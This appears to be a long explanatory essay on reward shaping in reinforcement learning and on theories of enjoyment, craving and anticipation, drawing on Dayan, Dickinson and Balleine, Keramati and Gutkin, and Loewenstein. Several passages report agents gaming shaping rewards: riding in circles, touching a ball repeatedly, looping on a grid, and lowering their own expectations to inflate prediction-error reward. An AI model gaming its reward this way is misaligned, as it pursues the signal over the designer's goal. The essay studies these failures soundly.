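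Designers can reward a forecast safely if they lower the discount factor to compensate. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) start with a rough guess h(s) at the value of each state. They add (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward and lower the discount factor to λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The two weights on the future add up to γ, so future reward isn't counted twice. With γ at 0.9, λ at 0.5 and a correct guess of 10 for the uneaten meal, waiting one step is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 10 = 9, the same as without the added reward. The agent also has less to learn, because it doesn't have to trace distant rewards back through many steps. A wrong guess can still mislead it. If h for the uneaten meal were 14, waiting would be worth 10.8. They therefore raise λ towards 1 during training, so that experience gradually replaces the guess.

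### Potential-based shaping

Adding extra reward to speed up learning is known as *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that never changes which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The theorem holds that the same policies are best with and without the extra reward, whatever the potentials are.

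Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the short proof. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra rewards, discounted and added up, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀) is left, where sₜ is the last state. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. It changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

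In the meal example, let the state before eating have a potential of 5 and the state after eating a potential of 0. Each step of waiting then adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 to the reward, and eating adds 0 − 5 = −5.

| Plan | Food only | With a bonus of 1.2 per step of waiting | With a potential of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat now | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Wait one step, then eat | 9 | 10.2 | 4 |
| Wait ten steps, then eat | 3.5 | 11.3 | −1.5 |
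| Never eat | 0 | 12 | −5 |

The potential lowers every plan's total reward by exactly 5. The agent still gets a reward for expecting the meal when it enters the state, but it loses that reward when it leaves.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change of reward is safe in every environment. Some other bonuses are safe in a particular environment, but a designer has to know something about its rewards to use them. A bonus of 0.5 for each step of waiting does no harm when the meal is worth 10. But if the meal is worth 4, never eating is worth 5, so the agent starves.

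### Riding in circles

The theorem explained some well-known failures. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. It learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost too little when it headed away. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a similar case in which a football-playing agent earns reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

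Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. Their agents had to cross a small grid to a goal, through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. In one condition, agents received a bonus for every step that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. The agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and after training they went round in loops in almost every test. This is unsurprising, because looping can give more reward than reaching the goal. An agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions. Repeating this forever gives bonuses with a discounted total of about 2, whereas reaching the goal gives at most 1.

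When the same distances served as potentials, most agents learned. Under this scheme, an agent that moves back and forth loses the reward it gained, apart from a small remainder due to discounting, which cannot change which policy is best.

### The same thing as a first guess

Adding potential-based reward has the same effect as changing an agent's starting value estimates. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two agents that learn a value estimate for each action in each state. One starts with estimates of 0 and receives potential-based extra reward. The other gets no extra reward, but its estimates start at the potential, Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their estimates.

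At the first meal, with a potential of 5, the first agent's error on eating is 10 − 5 + 0 − 0 = 5, where the −5 is the extra reward. The second agent expected 5 and received 10, so its error is also 5. The potential enters the first agent's error through the extra reward and the second's through its starting value, so the corrections match and the estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so the agents behave alike if they choose by comparing actions, as nearly all standard agents do.

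On this view, potential-based shaping gives the agent an early forecast, which experience then corrects. This makes it a safe way to add anticipation, and Dayan uses it to explain what enjoyment is for. But a poor potential is also as bad as poor initial estimates. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose estimates start too low may take an extremely long time to find a goal even once, because nothing encourages it to try unfamiliar actions.

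His proof is for agents that store each estimate separately in a table. Neural networks change many estimates whenever they learn from one experience, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence still holds for neural networks.

### Limits of the theorem

The cancellation in the proof leaves a term for the last state, γᵀΦ(sₜ), which can change the agent's choice if the task ends. Suppose the agent has only one step in which to eat, and the uneaten meal has a potential of 20. Eating gives 10 − 20 = −10 and waiting gives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, so the agent waits. It is rewarded for expecting the meal, and the task ends before a later step can subtract that reward. The usual remedy, which Grześ analysed in 2017, is to set the potential to zero wherever a task can end. Waiting then gives −20, so the agent eats.

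In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, this remedy could make agents more likely to step into lava early in training. Their potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into lava also ended the task, so lava had to have a potential of 0 too. Halfway along the route, a step into lava therefore earned an immediate 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra reward is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids lava. But an agent that has just begun to learn responds mostly to immediate rewards. In early training, with the larger of two fields of view, 53% of episodes ended in lava when the potential used straight-line distance, compared with 23% without the extra reward.

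The theorem also leaves open whether shaping helps the agent learn. On the lava task, potentials based on the shortest walkable route raised the average success rate over training from 56% to 84%, because they led agents to the gap. Potentials based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. On the wall task with a smaller field of view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-route potential never learned, although every run without it did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. When they added 1 to every potential except at the end states, 2 of 10 runs still failed. In theory, such a shift barely affects the ranking of policies, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it can change how well shaping works in neural networks.

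Anticipation raises a further difficulty because forecasts change as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials in 2012. The cancellation still works if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the one added when it arrived. Many modern agents store their experiences and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if such an agent updates the potential for one end of a stored step but not the other. And if the potentials depend on the agent's own estimates, the extended theorem applies to a larger problem in which those estimates are part of the state, so it does not guarantee that the best policy for the original task is preserved.

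Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, dealt with one such case directly. They used η times the agent's current value estimate as the potential, so the agent learns from

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s)

The factor γ(1 + η) from the runaway bonus appears again, but now the agent also subtracts its estimate for the state it is leaving. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the values settle if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9. With η at 0.05, the estimate for the uneaten meal settles at 9.5 instead of 10, and eating at once is still worth exactly 1 more than waiting a step. But in tests on 40 Atari games, the best η overall was about 2, far outside that range. The method seems to work better in practice than anyone can yet explain, though Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that it slowed learning in some environments.

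Other bonuses are hard to write as potentials. The main example is the curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate estimates for the task and for the bonus. By Bahrpeyma's account, it adjusts the bonus at every step so that an action that is worse for the task never has a higher combined value than a better one. This preserved the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections had removed it. The guarantee depends on the agent's behaviour becoming stable by the end of training.

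### Prediction errors as reward

An agent could treat its prediction errors as reward, as well as learning from them, and try to maximize their total. This would amount to seeking pleasant surprises. *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control* (2022) describes agents that seek out prediction errors to explore.

As long as the value estimates stay fixed, this changes nothing. The prediction error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based extra, with the value estimate as the potential. By the same cancellation, the discounted sum of all future errors is

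total discounted reward − V(s₀)

The agent cannot change V(s₀), its starting estimate, so it does best by collecting as much reward as possible. If it correctly values the meal at 10, eating now gives a total of 0 and waiting a step gives −1.

An agent that can influence its expectations can also increase its reward by lowering them at the right time. Suppose it arrives at a meal expecting 10, which adds 10 to its prediction error on arrival. If it lowers its expectation to 4 before eating, the error on eating is 10 − 4 = 6 instead of 0, although the meal is no better. The expectation added 10 on arrival, but only 4 is subtracted when the agent eats. The agent gains whenever it lowers an estimate between arriving in a state and leaving it, and loses whenever it raises one. So it has a reason to keep its expectations low and to avoid learning good news in advance.

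Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025) uses this dependence on expectations. It proposes an agent that chooses its own goals by how much prediction error it expects from pursuing each one. Each goal has its own value estimate, so the amount subtracted differs between goals, which can change the agent's choice. A familiar meal worth 10 that the agent expects to be worth 10 scores 0, while an untried meal worth 3 from which it expects nothing scores 3. Gershman considers this an advantage, because an agent that has solved a maze will look for a new challenge instead of solving the same maze forever.

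Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected error, to stop the agent neglecting good things it already knows about. With equal weights, a goal's score is its true value minus half its estimated value. The familiar meal then scores 10 − 5 = 5 and beats the untried one. He argues that such an agent would find it hard to gain by deceiving itself. If it decided that everything was rewarding, its expectations would rise too and the errors would disappear. If it learned more slowly to keep the errors large, it would make worse choices and lose value.

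The second argument depends on how much reward the agent loses through bad choices. If the agent could lower its estimate for the familiar meal from 10 to 4 and still choose well, the score would rise from 5 to 8. Gershman's mixture discourages low expectations only to the extent that they worsen behaviour, and he suggests that people may differ in how prone they are to this self-deception.

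## Enjoyment as an early estimate of what an outcome is worth

If craving can drive an animal to food without any enjoyment, it isn't obvious why evolution gave us enjoyment as well. A reader called cousin_it raised this question in a comment on Scott Alexander's blog post *Are wireheads happy?* A wirehead is a person or animal with an electrode in the brain's reward system, and the post argued that the current may produce craving without pleasure.

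One reply was that urges make an animal act but don't help it learn which acts are rewarding. Another reader doubted that learning needs pleasure, because a brain could strengthen the urge to do whatever turned out to be good for the animal. This reader guessed that seeking pleasure lets an animal learn to do new things without changing its basic desires, which leaves fewer chances for a mistaken change that nothing could later override. Others suggested mice that cannot make dopamine as a possible test, but disagreed about whether these mice fail to learn or learn but fail to act.

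Alexander's own answer, in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011), is that enjoyment is how reinforcement feels from the inside and craving is how motivation feels. The two usually occur together because animals are motivated to repeat what has rewarded them. One can occur without the other because learning depends on context. A man who loves popcorn may crave it in a cinema but never think of it at a car dealer's. Occasional rewards can also keep a golfer playing through a round that mostly annoys him.

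This view applies the single-reward theory to feelings, with enjoyment as the reward and craving coming from the forecast. Alexander himself warns that formal research doesn't take this view, and it is hard to reconcile with the rats that craved salt when starved of it, though they had never tasted it in that state. It also leaves out the fact that animals enjoy food well before the food does them any good.

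### Taste as a first guess

An animal needs food for its nutrients, but digestion is slow. By the time the nutrients arrive, the animal has done many other things, and its brain has to work out which of its actions produced the benefit. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *temporal credit assignment problem*. Dayan proposes that enjoyment helps solve it. Taste and smell provide an immediate guess at how nourishing the food is, and a signal from the gut provides the true value later. The guess serves as the potential in potential-based shaping.

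His model has no discounting, so the prediction error is

δ = r + [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

The part in square brackets is enjoyment. When a nourishing morsel enters the mouth, Φ rises from 0 to 1 and the animal gets an immediate reward of 1. When the gut signal arrives with the real reward of 1, Φ falls back to 0, and this drop cancels the real reward. Dayan compares enjoyment to a loan that digestion later repays.

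He simulated an animal that finds a morsel on 30% of trials. Ten steps later, digestion gives a reward of 1. Nothing happens on the other trials, so the correct value of the starting state is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no shaping, the average value of the starting state takes about 330 trials to reach half its final level. Learning is slow because the animal seldom finds food and each meal moves the value back by only one step, so the taste has no value until the tenth meal.

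With shaping, the first taste produces a prediction error of 1, and the starting state gains value at once. The average gets halfway in seven trials. A higher learning rate would also speed up learning in the animal without shaping, but its estimates would vary more from trial to trial.

This version assumes that the guess is right and lasts until digestion. In another simulation, Φ started at 1 and faded steadily to 0, and the gut reward was spread over five steps. The value of the starting state rose quickly, dipped a little between about trials 200 and 400, and then recovered. The dip occurs because each step of fading produces a small negative error, and these errors reach the starting state before the larger positive errors from digestion do. Eventually V compensates exactly for the faults in Φ, so V + Φ gives the correct forecast.

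The most testable simulation has three flavours and a learning rate of 0.4. Sweetness sets the size of the guess, and nutrition sets the size of the reward.

| Flavour | Sweetness | Nutrition | Learned value after one taste | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland but nourishing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sweet but empty | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nourishing | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The order of preference reverses completely. The sweet, empty flavour attracts the animal at first, but the gut reward never comes, and the drop in Φ from 2 to 0 produces a negative error that gradually removes the attraction. Φ doesn't change in this model, so the animal still enjoys the flavour after it has stopped seeking it. It ends up seeking the bland food most, which it doesn't enjoy. Craving and enjoyment can therefore diverge without any drug or brain damage.

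### Flavours and calories

As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run the experiment with three flavours, so both the different speeds of learning and the reversal were predictions. No direct test seems to have appeared since, but some experiments are relevant to parts of the account.

Physiologists have long used an apparatus called an electronic oesophagus to study how animals learn about flavours and nutrients. Whenever the animal licks one liquid, the apparatus pumps another straight into its stomach. According to Dayan, this work shows that what reaches the gut largely determines what animals later consume. Nutrients changed craving for the flavour much more than enjoyment of it, although researchers had expected them to work by making the flavour more enjoyable.

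Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, found something similar in people. They gave 52 healthy volunteers two flavours of sweetened yogurt to eat at home, each on two days. One flavour contained maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate that added 102 kilocalories. The other contained a thickener with a similar texture and almost no calories. Afterwards, the volunteers ate relatively more of the flavour that had contained maltodextrin, but they didn't rate it as more pleasant. The effect appeared only in people who had not already preferred that flavour.

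The model predicts this result if calories change V but not Φ. But both yogurts were equally sweet, so the experiment can't show whether sweetness speeds up learning or whether a sweet flavour without calories loses its attraction.

Enjoyment can change with experience, however. In *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* (2023), researchers paired a flavour with stimulation of one type of cell in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and the mice's licking then showed signs of both greater enjoyment and stronger craving. Direct brain stimulation is a poor substitute for digestion, but the taste aversions that follow sickness show that enjoyment can also change without such stimulation. The model allows for occasional changes in Φ, which don't affect the final values. These changes could still do lasting harm, because an animal that finds a food disgusting may never eat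 enough of it to discover that it was harmless.

### An outcome signal that is also a forecast

On Dayan's account, the pleasure of eating is a prediction of nourishment. Stew tastes good because similar tastes have usually been followed by nourishment, and the real outcome signal comes later from the gut. This makes anticipation and outcome harder to separate, since enjoyment comes with eating but gets its worth from the nourishment expected afterward.

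The gut signal may not be the real outcome either. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose, and the liver readily turns it into fat, a useful store of energy. Yet it seems to produce little of the gut signal that makes animals want a food. Dayan suggests that evolution may have given animals a built-in estimate of something like their expected lifetime. Any change in this estimate would serve as reward, and there may be no external reward. Every outcome signal would then be a forecast of something later. Enjoyment would still differ from the value estimate, because evolution supplies enjoyment while the animal learns the value estimate from experience.

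The model implies that a forecast should lose its influence when it turns out wrong. This seems too strict, because many people chew sugar-free gum for years although it provides almost no nutrition. Perhaps they never learn this because so many other sweet things they eat contain sugar. Similarly, when experimenters offer animals nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often fail to learn which pellet has which effect.

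That confusion points to a timing problem. Ideally, the signal from the taste would last until digestion, and the brain would keep track of which food each signal came from. Dayan thinks the first is hard and the second seems impossible. Research on sickness suggests that brains may not need a lasting signal. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) let mice drink a new flavour and made them feel ill half an hour later. The flavour had excited about a third of the neurons the researchers recorded in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about harm. Almost all of these neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, but the illness then reactivated them.

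Acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, may help animals learn to connect a flavour with illness that comes later. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, found that acetylcholine reaches the amygdala both when a mouse tries a new drink and when it later feels ill. The acetylcholine makes neurons there more responsive for long enough to link the two events.

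These findings remove one difficulty for the model but also weaken the case for it. If the brain can link a late signal from the gut to the right flavour, it has less need for an early estimate of the food's value. It would still need some way to credit the actions that led to the food, and nobody knows whether nutrients reactivate the brain's representation of a flavour as sickness does.

The evidence on dopamine is mixed too. If enjoyment enters the prediction error, an unexpected sweet taste should release dopamine even when it brings no energy. Tellez and colleagues found this in the lower striatum, where sugar and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose released the same amount of dopamine. Researchers disagree about where the gut signal goes. Han and colleagues traced it through the right branch of the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, to dopamine in the upper striatum.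 Fernandes and colleagues traced it through the left branch to dopamine neurons that mainly supply the lower striatum.

Human brain scans fit the model less well. In an experiment described in *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* (2025), people could not tell sugar from sucralose, but only sugar activated the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. In the model, the response to an empty sweetener can disappear with experience, as in the example with three flavours, where V at the moment of tasting falls to −2 and cancels the Φ of 2. But people who can't tell the two tastes apart should not have learned this about sucralose alone. The difference may come from a taste cue they were not aware of, or from a fast signal from the gut.

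*Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor* (2026) reports that people who expected sugar found an artificial sweetener more pleasant and had a stronger midbrain response to it. If enjoyment is an early estimate of what a drink is worth, this suggests that the estimate depends on what people expect as well as on taste.

### Tasting something to find out what it is worth

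Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed a different purpose for pleasure in a chapter of *Pleasures of the brain*. The idea began with a holiday in Palermo, where Dickinson, hot and thirsty, ate watermelon for the first time and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was violently sick. A few days later, thirsty again, he walked back to the same market for more watermelon. He felt briefly nauseous when he saw it but took a bite anyway. It tasted disgusting, and he has never knowingly eaten watermelon since.

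He had acquired an aversion on the first evening, but it didn't affect his plans until he tasted the fruit again. Dickinson and Balleine conclude that animals have two systems. One, made up of reflexes and habits, responds directly to hunger, thirst and sickness. The other plans with a forward model and stored values for the results. This planner has no direct access to the state of the body. When the animal tastes something, its enjoyment or disgust provides that information, and the planner stores a new value for it. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*.

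The same thing had happened to their rats with sugar water. To test whether the unpleasant reaction changed the value, the researchers gave some rats a drug against nausea at the second tasting. These rats later pressed the lever for sugar water more than rats that had tasted it without the drug. The drug made no difference when rats received it only while deciding whether to press. So the reaction matters when the rat sets the value, and the rat can then use the value without having the reaction again.

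The method works for pleasure as well. Midazolam, a sedative, makes food more enjoyable to rats. Rats that had eaten a food under the drug later pressed harder for it in a test where no food came. Rats also have to taste a food to learn how hunger changes its value. If they learn to press for a new food while hungry, they press just as much when full, unless they have already eaten that food while full.

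Dickinson and Balleine assign craving, which can change without the animal tasting the outcome again, to the system of reflexes and habits. In their view, the theory of craving did not explain why animals enjoy anything, and incentive learning gives enjoyment a function. Their answer resembles the buffer from the comments on Alexander's post, since desires change only when the animal feels pleasure or disgust it can learn from.

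Enjoyment has different roles in Dayan's theory and in incentive learning. For Dayan, it is a provisional estimate that signals from the gut can override. For Dickinson and Balleine, enjoyment is how the body's needs influence planning, and nothing in their account corrects it afterwards. In the yogurt experiment, calories changed how much people ate without changing how pleasant they found the yogurt. This is hard to explain on Dickinson and Balleine's account if people planned how much to eat, though they could reply that the calories had strengthened a habit. Ribeiro and colleagues also interpret their result as reinforcement of behaviour without a change in people's explicit judgement of the food. Both theories could be true if enjoyment provides an early estimate for learning habits and sets the values used in planning.

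Dickinson and Balleine also claim that the pleasure has to be conscious. The rats' behaviour shows that a reaction to the taste sets the value, but it can't show whether that reaction is conscious. The researchers accept that evolution could have used an unconscious sensor instead, much as a factory's control system uses a pressure gauge.

### Where the outcome signal comes from

All these theories take some signal from the body as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose near a set point. They define *drive*, D, as a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and reward as the fall in drive:

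r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple case, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. If an animal is 4 units short of glucose, a snack worth 1 unit lowers the drive from 16 to 9 and gives a reward of 7. If it is 1 unit short, the same snack gives a reward of 1. At the set point, the snack raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1. The reward therefore changes sign without the special rule that the simple model of craving needed for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same theory to how dopamine neurons respond to salt.

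An agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at later steps. The total discounted reward is then

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later drives low. This holds only if γ is below 1. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so an agent that nearly starved before its final meal would get as much as one that ate regularly.

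The formula is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, except that it does not multiply the new potential by γ. If it did, everything after D₀ would cancel, so the agent would earn the same total reward whatever it did and would have no reason to eat.

A reward of this kind can produce anticipatory behaviour without a separate signal for anticipation. In one experiment, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response from only the penalty for being too cold.

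Keramati and Gutkin also treat taste as an estimate. In their model, the brain uses taste to predict what food will do to the body and immediately calculates the reward from that prediction. Saccharin is attractive because its taste leads the brain to overestimate the benefit. They support this with an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water in the mouth learned to peck the yellow key. In related tests, the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped, whether or not they had swallowed it.

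In this theory, the estimate is the reward itself, and no later signal corrects it. This makes the theory simpler than Dayan's but less accurate for food. It implies that food an animal never tastes gives no reward. That fits the water experiment, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite evidence that rodents come to prefer sugar for its effects after swallowing, even when they can't taste it.

Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but the reward that best promotes them need not measure either directly. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave simulated agents a *fitness* score, separate from their reward, to represent what evolution selects for or what a designer wants. They then searched for the reward that led the agents to the highest fitness by the end of their lives.

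In one experiment, agents lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by 1 for every step on which an agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and the best one gave these values:

| State of the agent | Fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
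| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent received 0.04 less reward when it was also thirsty, although thirst did not itself reduce fitness. Agents with this penalty learned to go back and forth between food and water, and did far better than agents whose reward depended only on hunger. When the penalty was too large, relief from thirst was so rewarding that the agents drank too much and ate too little.

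A second experiment produced a reward for something like curiosity. The food was in boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps. Under the best reward, being hungry was slightly less bad when the agent had just opened a box. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared.

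The extra rewards help because the agents have limited time to learn. A drink is valuable because it helps the agent eat several steps later, so an agent rewarded only for eating has a credit assignment problem like the one in digestion. A reward for drinking shortens the delay. Evolution can build in this reward because water is useful everywhere, but each agent still has to learn where to find it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited artificial agent can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

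The thirst penalty is not a loan in Dayan's sense, because nothing later cancels it. The search covered only rewards that depended on hunger and thirst, so it can't show whether potential-based shaping would have done as well. But if evolution selected animals' rewards in a similar way, animals may keep enjoying some things more than the later benefits justify, because that enjoyment helped their ancestors on average.

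## Looking forward and dread as part of what is valued

People can find waiting pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Someone who books a summer holiday in February may enjoy looking forward to it for months, and someone who books a root canal that far ahead may spend the spring dreading it. A plan based only on the value of the holiday and the root canal themselves leaves out much of what the two people feel.

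In 1789, Jeremy Bentham listed the pleasures and pains of expectation among the ingredients of utility. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, wrote that anticipation of a holiday is stronger if the holiday is longer or promises more enjoyment, and that it grows slowly at first, then faster and faster until the eve of departure.

Later economists mostly used discounted utility, a model in which outcomes count for less the longer they are delayed. On this model, people should take every pleasure at once and put off every pain, as would a reinforcement learning agent that received only outcome signals. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, went back to Jevons because people often do the opposite. They keep a good bottle of champagne for years, or ask the dentist for an earlier appointment.

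### A kiss and a shock

Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice, either at once or after various delays. He also asked what they would pay to avoid a harmless but painful electric shock. The table gives the average answers as a share of what the students would pay if the event were immediate.

| Delay | Kiss | Avoiding the shock |
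|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

The students would pay the most for a kiss if it came in three days, and they would pay nearly twice as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid one now. For gains and losses of money, delay reduced the amounts in the usual way. This may be because people can save and borrow, so the date of a payment need not determine when they enjoy the money.

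People might postpone a pleasure for other reasons, such as to build an appetite for a good dinner. Loewenstein chose the kiss partly because three days of preparation would hardly improve it more than one day would. But the question was hypothetical, and the answers varied widely. The average of 1.78 has a standard error of 0.49, so on its own it is weak evidence that people prefer to wait.

He also asked 37 students how much money they would want immediately in return for spending three hours cleaning hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year. Only two asked for less for the later date, although discounting alone would make a distant chore seem less of a burden.

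### Why people postpone brief pleasures

Loewenstein's model adds the pleasure of looking forward to the pleasure of the event. Suppose an event starts after a delay T, lasts for a time L, and gives constant enjoyment u while it lasts. At a time t before it starts, the person gets this much pleasure from looking forward:

(α/ν) × u × (1 − e^(−νL)) × e^(−ν(T − t))

Here α (alpha) is how vividly the person can imagine the event, and ν (nu) is how quickly the feeling weakens as the event gets further away. Loewenstein writes δ for ν, but δ usually denotes a prediction error. The last factor grows as t approaches T, which gives the rise that Jevons described.

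The person discounts all future pleasure at an ordinary rate r, including the pleasure of looking forward. Loewenstein assumes that ν is larger than r, since people save for a retirement that gives them no thrill yet. Adding everything up gives the value of the event for each possible delay. A short postponement raises this value if

(α/ν)(1 − e^(−νL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

The left side is the extra anticipation the person gains by waiting a little longer, and the right side is the value the event loses through the delay. For a very brief event, the two sides are close to αL and rL, so postponing is better if α is greater than r. For a very long event, they approach α/ν and 1, so α has to exceed ν. This is harder to satisfy because a long event loses more value when delayed, while its later parts are too far off to add much to the anticipation.

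Suppose r is 0.05 per day, ν is 0.5 and α is 0.1. For a day out, the left side is 0.079 and the right side is 0.049, so the person should postpone it, ideally by about 22 hours. For a ten-day trip, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.39, so the person should leave at once.

With the signs reversed, the same condition predicts when people will hurry to get a pain over with. They should hurry if the pain is brief and easy to imagine, like a shock, and put it off if its effects are permanent, like the loss of a leg. The model also fits a common way people deal with dentists. Delay at first makes a treatment worse because it adds dread, but a very long delay makes it better because the treatment is so far away. A man may therefore ignore his teeth for years, then ask for the first available appointment when a reminder sets a deadline.

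Vividness is harder to measure, but people try to change it. Loewenstein describes school districts that sent pupils down a ramp in a wheeled chair, which stopped abruptly at five miles an hour, to show them what a car crash feels like. The ride taught them few new facts about crashes, but it made the consequences of bad driving easier to imagine.

Looking forward to one event can also change the best time for another. When Loewenstein offered students a French dinner this weekend or next, 84% chose next weekend. When he added a lobster dinner two weekends away to both options, 57% wanted the French dinner this weekend. He argued that the lobster dinner already gave them plenty to look forward to in the second week, so they spread the pleasures out. This violates a standard assumption in economics, that an event common to both options shouldn't affect the choice between them.

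### A meal that is always six steps away

The agent whose meal never spoils can also enjoy looking forward. The meal is again worth 10, and γ is 0.9. At each step of waiting, the agent gets a pleasure equal to a fraction η of the meal's discounted value at that moment. If it plans to eat in n steps, looking forward gives it η × 10γⁿ now. At the next step the pleasure is greater because the meal is closer, but the agent discounts it by one step, and the two effects cancel. Each step of waiting therefore adds the same amount, and the whole plan is worth

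10γⁿ(1 + ηn)

With η at 0.3, the values are as follows.

| Steps before eating | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 8.5 |

The best plan is to wait six steps. Unlike the agent with the runaway bonus, this one looks forward only to the food, and its plan has a definite end.

But the agent may not keep to the plan. After one step it still has a meal worth 10 and the same preferences, so if it plans again, it will again choose to wait six steps, and if it replans at every step, it will never eat. Loewenstein calls this *reverse time inconsistency*, because economists usually worry about people who consume earlier than they had planned. His example is children who hoard their Halloween sweets until the sweets go stale and get thrown out.

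Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, added anticipatory feelings to the standard theory of choice under uncertainty and found that they can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. In the example, this happens because the agent has already had its pleasure from looking forward when the sixth step arrives, and no later choice can take that away. Eating would bring 10 more, while a new plan would bring 14.9. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (2010) also shows that a person can be inconsistent even if their preferences are the same in every period.

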